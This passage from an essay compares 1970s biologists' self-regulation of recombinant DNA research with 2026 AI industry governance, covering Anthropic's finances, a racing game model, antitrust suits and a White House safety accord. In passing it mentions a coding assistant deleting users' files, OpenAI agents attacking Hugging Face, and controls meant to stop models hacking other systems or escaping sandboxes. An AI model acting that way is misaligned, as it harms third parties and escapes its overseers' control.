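That changed within three years. The venture capital firm Kleiner-Perkins put $100,000 into Genentech, which spent it on cloning the insulin gene in Boyer's university laboratory. Howard Goodman, at the same university, and Walter Gilbert at Harvard were trying to clone the same gene. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's group, cloned rat insulin DNA in a plasmid that he mistakenly thought the NIH had cleared for use. The group discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. To one observer in Boyer's laboratory at the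 time, it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". One breach is weak evidence about a whole field, but it contrasts with the earlier moratorium, which Berg and Singer say everyone observed.

### Berg's warning and the money in 2026

In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg warned that scientists in public institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. His own field had nearly waited too long. He knew of one pending patent when the 1975 conference opened, and Genentech already existed by the time the NIH issued its guidelines.

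Companies already dominate research on frontier AI, and Anthropic's finances give an idea of how much they have at stake. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had committed to spend nearly $900 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It then raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, had raised $75 billion in June. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own offering, probably in 2027, and Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than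 $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate to cover its spending commitments, so its plans depend on growth. Primack (2026) writes in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the big AI companies in general need more investment because revenue is not keeping pace with spending. A biologist who deferred an experiment in 1974 still received a salary and owed nothing to investors, whereas an AI company that stops growing still has to pay for the data centres it has ordered.

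Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. If that growth continued, and a pause as long as the biologists' set it back by seven months, the company's revenue at a given date would, by a rough calculation, be less than a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Growth that fast cannot last, and a company that pauses training can go on selling the models it has, as Anthropic is doing now. The true cost would therefore be smaller, but still far larger than any the signatories of the 1974 letter agreed to bear.

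### Two firms and a prize

An invented example shows how the size of the prize affects the decision to hold back. Two firms, Alder and Birch, each earn 8 if both hold back. If Alder races alone, it earns *g* more, but racing also creates an expected harm of *h* (the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost), which the two firms share equally.

| | Alder's result | Birch's result |
|---|---|---|
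| Both hold back | 8 | 8 |
| Only Alder races | 8 + *g* − *h*/2 | 8 − *h*/2 |

If Alder expects Birch to hold back, it does best to hold back too as long as 8 ≥ 8 + *g* − *h*/2, which means the feared harm *h* must be at least twice the prize *g*. The harm must be at least 12 if the prize is 6, but only 2 if the prize is 1.

In the range between those extremes, racing is bad for the pair but good for the racer. Suppose that *g* is 6 and *h* is 10. Racing raises Alder's payoff from 8 to 9 but cuts Birch's to 3, so their total falls from 16 to 12. This happens whenever *h* is more than *g* but less than 2*g*, so a larger prize widens the range as well as raising the threshold.

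Each firm's decision depends on the harm it expects. If Alder expects a harm of 20 and Birch a harm of 4, and the prize is worth 6, Alder will hold back and Birch will race. This is one reason the executives who opposed a coordinated slowdown in September matter as much as those who endorsed it. The biologists of 1974 also disagreed about the danger, but the prize was small, so even those who thought the risk was slight had little reason to break the moratorium.

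The example leaves out several things that would matter to a real company. The table below changes one at a time, keeping the prize at 6.

| Change to the example | Expected harm needed to deter racing |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| The harm comes years later, and firms count it at half its size | 24 |
| Nine-tenths of the harm falls on outsiders | 120 |
| A firm that races alone loses 4 in recruits and customers | 4 |
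| Inspectors expose the racer early, which halves its gain | 6 |

Harm to outsiders makes the largest difference in the table, and probably in reality. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Insurance premiums normally make a company pay in advance for some of the danger it creates. Where nobody can insure the loss, much of it would fall on the victims, and the company has less reason to take it into account. The biologists had more reason to consider the danger, because the person doing a dangerous experiment would probably have been the first to fall ill.

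The delay between a model's release and any harm it causes also weakens the incentive to hold back. An executive can collect the reward for a successful model this year, while a flaw in it may do damage after the executive has left and the early investors have sold their shares. Reputation and inspection strengthen the incentive for caution, which is why Amodei puts so much weight on both.

The thresholds assume that Alder expects Birch to hold back, but verification also matters when Alder does not expect this. If Alder thinks that Birch is already racing and that the whole harm will come either way, it has no harm to avoid by stopping, however large *h* is. Both firms may then race although each would prefer that neither did. Embedded evaluators could help even if they never caught anyone, by letting each firm see that the other had stopped.

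### Why an agreement may be illegal

Alder and Birch could try to solve their problem with a contract, but it might break antitrust law, which forbids rival companies to agree to restrict competition. Academic biologists could make an equivalent agreement in 1974 because it would not delay anything they were selling to the public. American courts condemn a "naked restraint", an agreement that does nothing except limit competition, without much further inquiry. They judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. Courts could treat an agreement to improve products more slowly as a naked restraint or judge it by the rule of reason.

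On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the companies' leaders agreed to a slowdown by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals, and that the coordination began with the July petition by employees. The plaintiffs say that subscribers will get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, only to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

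The endorsements may not have amounted to an agreement, since the executives did not all promise the same things and their companies went on releasing models. But the plaintiffs' distinction between individual and collective restraint matters whether or not they win. In the invented example, individual restraint is enough only when the feared harm is at least twice the prize. When the harm is smaller than that, firms need the kind of agreement the plaintiffs object to.

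The plaintiffs still have reason to be suspicious, because firms in a cartel also earn more by holding back together. The payoffs of Alder and Birch would look much the same if they were only saving money on research. The example also leaves out the customers, who would lose the better product. Outsiders would need evidence about the danger to tell a safety agreement from a cartel, and the companies hold most of that evidence.

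Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem. He asked the government to mediate between the companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) had already supported a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Some senators had also tried to attach an exemption to the defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

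Officials and critics of the industry resisted the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration had dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep newcomers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed a different structure for safety talks. A waiver for conversations about safety would protect much less than one that covered an agreement to slow development, and it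 is easier to defend.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists about an exemption in November, and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Others did not trust Congress to write a sensible exemption, or thought technology would soon make it obsolete, whereas an agency can amend or withdraw guidance. They suggested existing tools such as the Justice Department's business review letters, which tell companies whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks the companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

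One respondent raised a harder problem. If agencies accept that safety can justify less competition, they have to weigh safety against competition, which antitrust law does not normally do. The Supreme Court may have ruled this out in a 1978 case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price on the ground that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court held that a defendant could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The argument that racing to develop AI is dangerous is close to the one the engineers lost.

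Guidance also leaves companies open to private suits, as the September suit shows. A business review letter describes what the Justice Department intends to do, and does not stop private customers from suing. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so a company might reasonably refuse to join an agreement that the government had said it would tolerate. A statute requiring every frontier company to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next would avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything. Companies can also slow down separately, as Anthropic has done. An agreement to stop among the people doing the work, like the one Berg and his colleagues made, carries the most legal risk.

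### When safety pays

Business interests can favour caution. Genentech won the race to make human insulin with a method that also avoided the main hazard. Under the NIH guidelines, cloning the natural human gene required a maximum-containment laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, two synthetic-DNA chemists at the City of Hope hospital, to build an artificial gene instead. Because the artificial gene could not contain hidden viral DNA, the rules for natural human genes did not apply. Gilbert's group had to take its rat genes to a maximum-containment laboratory in Britain. Genentech's bacteria produced insulin in 1978. Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA had changed the plan.

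The NIH rules made the safer method the more profitable one. Without them, a company would have had less reason to pay for an artificial gene when natural DNA was available. Amodei hopes for the same effect from his proposed law, which would make a company wait until its safeguards had caught up with its models.

Stanford tried to turn the patent into a safety measure. When scientists criticised the application in June 1976, Cohen answered that the university would require companies licensing the technique to follow the NIH guidelines, which did not otherwise bind them. A patent holder can refuse a licence to anyone who breaks its conditions. But Yi finds little evidence that this approach controlled how anyone used the technique, and Reimers had conceded in 1974 that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint.

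Amodei thinks companies can be rewarded for safety without a rule. He has said that recruits' choices push companies to copy one another's safety practices, and in his November essay he adds that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but claims that the rewards for safety can offset it.

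Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told ABC News that people should judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether the planes arrive on time and do not crash. The comparison works for faults that customers notice, such as a coding assistant deleting their files, but less well for harm to third parties. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, whereas OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not bought them.

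Investors have so far been tolerant. They bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down, although revenue growing twelvefold may have reassured them more than his statements on safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests. That gives Amodei some legal room to hold back, but it doesn't stop shareholders from selling. He announced the delay to Anthropic's next model on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. OpenAI said that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, which may be a real sacrifice or a convenient explanation in a nervous market.

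## Self-governance as a way to avoid regulation

People who write safety rules for their own field may want to reduce a danger, to forestall a stricter law, or both. Critics have long suspected the biologists of 1975 of trying to forestall a law, and many now suspect AI companies of the same. Their complaint is that insiders wrote rules to keep legislators out, that this worked, and that the public was worse off as a result. Any of these claims can be true without the others. A field can try to forestall a law and fail, or it can honestly try to protect people and, by succeeding, persuade legislators that no law is needed. Whether insiders' rules are adequate and legitimate depends mostly on whether the public was worse off, though people argue more about motives.

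### What the biologists wanted

The 1974 letter would have been a poor way to escape the government's attention. Its signatories invited a federal agency, the NIH, to write guidelines when Congress was not considering any law on the subject. A biologist who mainly wanted to avoid regulation would have kept quiet, for the same reason that the debate worried Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Abelson feared that it would disturb the public and "could lead to harmful restrictions on all scientific research".

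By the 1975 conference, participants were openly worried about legislation. When the plasmid group proposed its detailed rules, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned, by Fredrickson's account, that the recommendations were in danger of "crystallizing into legislation". He objected to the rules because legislators might copy them. The lawyers' warnings the next evening, by contrast, made participants keener to write the rules themselves. Berg wrote in 2008, in a passage that Guttinger quotes, that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This is strong evidence of motive because Berg was the chief organiser, although he was writing more than thirty years later.

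After the conference, some of the letter's signatories openly opposed legislation. Berg told Congress that proposals to control scientific enquiry would discourage young scientists from entering the field. Watson campaigned from 1975 against any law on recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. The claim that the scientists acted to avoid regulation is therefore wrong about the letter, partly right about the conference, and right about what several of them did afterwards.

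### The Cambridge review

Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, held his first hearings two months after the conference. He complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. One critic quoted in TIME compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first city to pass a law on recombinant DNA research. Early in 1976 Harvard advertised a meeting in a local newspaper's classifieds about plans to "renovate" laboratory space. The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, though Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment, for that research. Several Harvard biologists thought the plan unsafe, and in June a local weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the university for years.

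Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to turn a question of national research policy into a question of public health in a crowded city. That gave Cambridge legal power to act, because Massachusetts towns could already prohibit activities that threatened their residents' health. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5–4 in July 1976 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and set up a board to examine the hazards.

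In a 1976 letter for the City of Cambridge, the city manager, James Sullivan, rejected a board of supporters and opponents of the research because he expected antagonism. He instead appointed a panel of citizens that included a nun, an engineer, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who later wrote *Genetic Alchemy*. The panel heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Its members visited laboratories and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research. In January 1977 they concluded unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The Harvard Crimson reported that Wald and Matthew Meselson, who disagreed about the research, both praised the panel's work.

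The council adopted almost all the recommendations on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies that took no NIH money. It also went further than the NIH:

- Laboratories had to use a weakened host for every P3 experiment and try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in their workers' intestines.
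- Each institution's safety committee had to include a community representative approved by a city board.
- Nobody could do P4 work in Cambridge at all.
- If the NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, a city committee had to agree before a laboratory could follow.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

The citizens' review had held up research for seven months, according to The Economist's *One city's concern*. The biologists' own deferral had lasted as long. Baltimore complained to MIT's head of academic affairs that the city forbade work the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. According to the history on the National Library of Medicine's site, none of the federal, state or local controls proposed in the 1970s became law, but Cambridge did enact one.

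### Sixteen bills and no federal law

Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research by 1978. Three of the proposals show how much they differed:

| Proposal | Rules | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Richard Ottinger, 1977 | Strict adherence to the NIH guidelines | Fines of up to $50,000, and prison |
| Senator Kennedy, 1977 | An 11-member national commission would set standards and license laboratories | Loss of the licence, and fines of up to $10,000 a day |
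| Representatives Harley Staggers and Paul Rogers, 1978 | The NIH's containment rules would apply to everyone for two years | Loss of grants, a $5,000 fine, or a court injunction |

Scientists lobbied hardest against Kennedy's bill. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that the Brandeis biologist Harlyn Halvorson argued the bill overstated the hazards, created an unnecessary bureaucracy and gave lay people too much authority. Six of the bill's 11 commissioners would have been non-biologists, although they could have come from medicine or physics. One university lobbyist hoped the Senate would leave the bill alone over the summer recess "so it can fester awhile".

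Many of these scientists nevertheless wanted a federal law. In the spring of 1977 researchers urged Congress to set uniform national rules because Cambridge and other towns were starting to write their own. Leaders of more than two dozen scientific groups agreed on principles for a bill. They wanted a government department to regulate the research, with the ability to modify the standards, and local safety committees with substantial powers and many researchers as members. Universities also wanted federal law to override local law. Harvard withdrew its support from a House bill after an amendment weakened the override, The Harvard Crimson reported, and Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new one.

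In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum written for a House subcommittee early in 1978, Zimmerman blamed the bills' failure on a flood of amendments on minor procedural points and then on inertia. He maintained that the relevant subcommittees, the White House, the NIH and most scientists had always agreed that the NIH guidelines should apply to everyone. The administration had looked at applying them to companies under an existing law on communicable diseases. It found that this would work legally but feared setting a precedent for using the same power to regulate many other activities.

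Meanwhile the evidence grew more reassuring. In February 1978 Berg drafted an update to his 1974 letter, citing more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Kennedy, facing opposition from scientists, withdrew support for his own bill.

Self-governance probably helped to prevent a federal law, because Congress could see that most laboratories already followed rules. But it had also drawn attention to the subject, and nobody can say whether legislators would have acted without the publicity. Baltimore thought that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did", whereas Watson called the affair a "tactical mistake". In Cambridge, legislators put the rules that came out of self-governance into law.

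### Who chose the question?

Historians and sociologists who criticise the 1975 conference mostly object to how the biologists framed the problem, rather than to the quality of the rules. They argue that by defining the problem as laboratory safety, on which they were the experts, the biologists decided what everyone else could discuss. Scheffler describes a version of this argument by Herbert Gottweis, who thought that ranking experiments by risk let critics dispute the safety of the work while molecular biologists remained in charge. Susan Wright described Congress's failure to regulate private companies as a "non-decision".

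Hurlbut goes further, arguing in Blue and Hogan's summary that the Asilomar approach "gets democracy wrong" because the public, not just the people who stand to profit from a technology, should help decide what it is for. In 2018, he and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and democracy, proposed an international observatory to bring a wider range of views into the governance of gene editing.

Some people made the same objection at the time. Alexander Capron told the participants in 1975 that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision". Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, argued on television in 1977 that the real issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". The NIH guidelines specified how to do an experiment safely and assumed that it was worth doing, so they gave little help to a citizen who agreed with Signer.

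The Cambridge review complicates this criticism. The biologists did not write the panel's instructions, and its members thought that decisions about risks and benefits should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". Yet the panel also treated the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its remit, because the council had asked it about public health. The city had chosen that question partly because its legal powers covered health but not the purposes of science. The narrow question therefore suited the biologists but was not entirely their doing, and no public body had the job of asking the broader one.

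Defenders of the guidelines reply that they were quick to adopt and easy to change. The NIH adopted interim rules for its grant holders the day after the conference, while Congress debated bills for more than a year and passed none. Berg and Singer argue that governments often regulate a hazard only after it has done visible harm, or keep strict rules after learning that the risk is minimal, two mistakes the NIH guidelines avoided.

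The point about speed is convincing, but the one about flexibility is weaker, because a law can be flexible too. The 1978 bill would have expired after two years and let the secretary of health exempt harmless work. Most members of the NIH's committee were biomedical researchers, and they had to decide when to relax rules that burdened their own field. The evidence justified relaxing them, but nobody found out whether the committee would have tightened the rules as readily if the evidence had shown greater danger.

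Binding law also did less harm than the scientists had feared. When the biotechnology company Biogen was choosing a site for its American laboratory in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge, partly because "the battle […] has been fought" there and nobody knew what neighbouring towns would do. The city had accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA rules in 1978, and Biogen worked with officials to restore them. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected mainly to a full permit review every year, which might have closed a plant it had just paid for.

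Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a hearing, the city considered a ban, and the company gave up on the site. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had passed rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research. The cluster may owe more to the universities than to the rules, but the rules evidently did not prevent it.

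The insiders' rules were adequate for laboratory safety. Their legitimacy came partly from outsiders such as the Cambridge panel, who could have rejected the rules but chose to strengthen them. In 2000, at a retrospective meeting organised by Capron, many of the conference's original organisers agreed that their model no longer suited new technologies. By then commercial interests had created conflicts of interest, and disputes over genetically modified food had shown that scientists' assurances about containment did not satisfy the public.

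### The 2017 principles and the promises of 2023

Blue and Hogan accuse the Future of Life Institute of repeating the biologists' mistake with its 2017 AI conference. They argue that the institute gave the public no say in the agenda, helped industry keep control of how governments regulate AI, and used the conference to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. They point out that prominent critics of AI, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, were absent, and that the people most exposed to biased systems had no voice there.

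The criticism about participation is fair, because the institute invited the guests and the public first saw the principles when they were finished. The charge of avoiding regulation is much less convincing. Blue and Hogan write that many sessions dealt with ways to circumvent regulation, but the session on law that they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI. Congress was not considering a general AI law in January 2017, so there was no bill to block. Six years later, in its pause letter, the institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop.

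The commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023 are a better case, because Congress was already holding hearings on AI. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises, and nine more companies joined later. The promises included having people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous faults before release, protecting the weights of unreleased models, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering much the same issues took effect.

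In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. A zero does not prove neglect, since a company may protect its weights well without publishing the details, but it does mean that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its promise.

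One part of the 2023 arrangement briefly became compulsory. In October of that year, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The voluntary promises had helped to prepare this rule, but because it was an executive order, President Trump was able to revoke it in January 2025.

### Overriding the states

American states have been quicker than Congress to pass AI laws, much as Cambridge was quicker to regulate recombinant DNA research. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that the ban's supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

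In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them, and asked his advisers to draft a national law to replace them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may discourage a state from passing one.

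Harvard's lobbyists also wanted a federal override in 1977, and a company that operates nationwide can reasonably object to following 50 different sets of rules. But the 1977 House bill would have replaced local rules with a federal standard, the NIH guidelines, and Zimmerman's 1978 version would have let a town keep a stricter rule if it was necessary to protect health or the environment. The House's 2025 ban offered no federal safety standard in exchange.

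OpenAI had proposed a trade of this kind in March 2025, when it suggested to the White House that AI companies work voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state laws. This is the clearest evidence that an AI company has offered self-governance as a substitute for law. The biologists' rules were acceptable in Cambridge because the city could refuse them, and if such a trade succeeded, it would remove the comparable power over AI.

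### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

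1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

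The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, and noted that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

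Set beside the biologists' rules, the accord is thorough about who should check and vague about what they should check for:

| | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Laboratories with NIH money | Everyone doing the research in the city | Nobody, by law; six companies promised to |
| Standard of safety | A containment level for each type of experiment | The same levels, plus local conditions | None stated |
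| Who checks | The institution's safety committee and the NIH | A city committee that can visit laboratories | Company staff, an outside evaluator and company directors |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | Fines and closure | None |

An auditor needs a standard to audit against. If a company's own policy allows a 5 per cent chance that a model will break out of its sandbox, an evaluator could honestly certify that the controls were "working as intended". The signatories may set a common standard when they meet.

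Unlike the 1974 letter, the accord provides for outside checks. Zuckerberg and Huang signed it, though they had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier. They could sign because the accord requires good management but does not require anyone to slow down.

People who signed or supported the accord drew different conclusions from it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu interprets the accord as Washington's formal choice of industry self-regulation. But the accord also mentions that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, so both Amodei and Sacks can find support in it.

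### Companies that ask for a law

Some AI companies have supported regulation. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California bill, since enacted, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal law Amodei proposed would go much further than the accord and give auditors the power to block a release. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have no reason to propose this.

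Critics answer that established companies can afford rules that would ruin a newcomer. If audits cost each developer $30 million a year, Anthropic, which takes in about $68 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, would spend less than 0.05 per cent of its revenue on them. A start-up with revenue of $60 million would spend half. Legislators can largely solve this problem with a threshold. The California law reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom the same audits would cost less than 6 per cent of revenue. Amodei's proposal would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

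A threshold only partly answers the complaint, because a challenger would face the full burden just as it caught up with the leaders. An auditor's power to block releases would also affect companies that publish their weights the most, because they can't correct a model after release. That may be a good reason to be strict with them, but strictness would also help Anthropic and OpenAI, whose strongest models are closed.

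A company's request for regulation should also be compared with the rules it would otherwise face. In 1977, Halvorson's coalition and Harvard both supported a federal law, but wanted it to be milder than Kennedy's bill or Cambridge's ordinance. OpenAI opposed an earlier California safety bill in 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle the matter, although no federal law was close to passing. Anthropic's support for the later California law is more persuasive evidence that a company wanted regulation, because that law added to its duties without replacing any other rules.

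### Telling delay from preparation

The best evidence of whether companies use self-governance to avoid regulation would be their response to a bill that required only what they have already promised, such as one making the accord's four layers compulsory. The signatories should already be paying for the controls and the auditors, so the bill would add little expense, but it would take away their freedom to stop. A company that supported it would be using voluntary rules as a step towards law, while opposition would show that a company valued this freedom, though it might also have honest objections to the drafting, as many scientists did in 1977.

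Whether voluntary commitments delay regulation or prepare for it depends as much on officials as on what companies intend. Cambridge turned the NIH guidelines into law less than eight months after they appeared, and Biden made part of the 2023 commitments compulsory within about three months. Trump has so far used the 2026 accord to argue that companies can police themselves and has tried to override state laws, which both suggest delay. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal standard at least as strict as the accord, that would be evidence that the accord had prepared for regulation.

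Voluntary rules can also help legislators write laws later by producing evidence. The NIH relaxed its guidelines after biologists had published hundreds of experiments, and anyone in Congress could read the results. The accord's evaluators may learn a great deal about which controls fail and how often, but the companies don't have to publish the findings. If they don't, legislators who return to the subject in two years will have to ask the companies what the evaluators found.

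## Conditions for proceeding in genome editing and in AI

Legislators who turn a voluntary promise into law have to define exactly what would break it and, if the promise is to refrain from something, what would end it. The fifth premise of the argument from Asilomar is that researchers who stop know what would allow them to start again. Biologists have been trying to write such a condition for editing human embryos since 2015, and AI companies have been writing their own conditions since 2023.

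These conditions take two forms. An "until" rule forbids an activity until a condition is met. For example, doctors may not implant an edited embryo until the technique is safe. An if-then commitment allows the activity but requires specific action if a stated condition is met. For example, if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer must put stated safeguards in place or stop. The 1974 letter was an until rule, while AI companies' safety policies consist mostly of if-then commitments.

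The same condition can often be written as either an until rule or an if-then commitment. The two differ when people disagree about whether the condition holds. An until rule keeps the work stopped during the disagreement, so the people who want to proceed have to find the evidence. An if-then commitment lets the work continue, which puts the burden on whoever suspects a danger. Much therefore depends on who judges the condition and whether anyone can measure it.

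### The 2015 summit on gene editing

In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, gathered 18 people in Napa, California, to discuss editing human embryos, eggs and sperm. They included Berg and Baltimore, both signatories of the 1974 letter. According to the Science History Institute's podcast *The CRISPR Babies* (2025), some of the group were in a hurry to publish because of a rumour that someone in China was about to report work on human embryos. Junjiu Huang did soon publish such an experiment, though he had used embryos that could not have developed into children.

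That December more than 500 people attended a summit in Washington hosted by the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China. Baltimore chaired the organising committee and Berg was a member. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy, and until there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". No proposed use met either condition, and the committee wanted the question revisited regularly.

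The committee thought that scientists should edit embryos in the laboratory, but it opposed starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A doctor who implants an edited embryo knows they are doing so, as does everyone else in the room, so in this respect the line was as clear as the one in the 1974 letter.

The conditions for crossing the line were much less clear. Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist on the committee, told the Science History Institute that editing will never be completely safe, so somebody will have to make a value judgment about when it is safe enough. The committee did not say who should decide. Baylis also doubted that the whole world would ever reach a consensus, but she insisted that people would be better off for having tried. The summit itself "was not designed to produce consensus among the participants", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene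 editing is a social and political matter*.

The committee hoped that the academies would set up a permanent international forum. The forum could have judged whether the conditions for proceeding had been met, but the committee wanted it only to discuss, advise and coordinate, and left each country to regulate its own scientists. Three years later, the organisers of the next summit were still calling for a forum.

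### He Jiankui's reading of the criteria

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A 2017 report from the US National Academies allowed him to claim that he had acted within published criteria. Under the report, clinical trials "might be permitted" for compelling medical reasons, once laboratory studies had shown that editing was safe and where no reasonable alternative existed. Broad societal consensus was no longer a precondition. KQED (2018) reported that he defended his experiment partly by citing this report. He told the Hong Kong summit that HIV was a leading cause of death in several countries and a serious unmet need. He had laboratory results that he considered adequate and approval from an ethics panel, though the panel belonged to a different hospital from the one where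 he worked on the embryos. No body was responsible for deciding whether a proposed use met the criteria, so he decided for himself.

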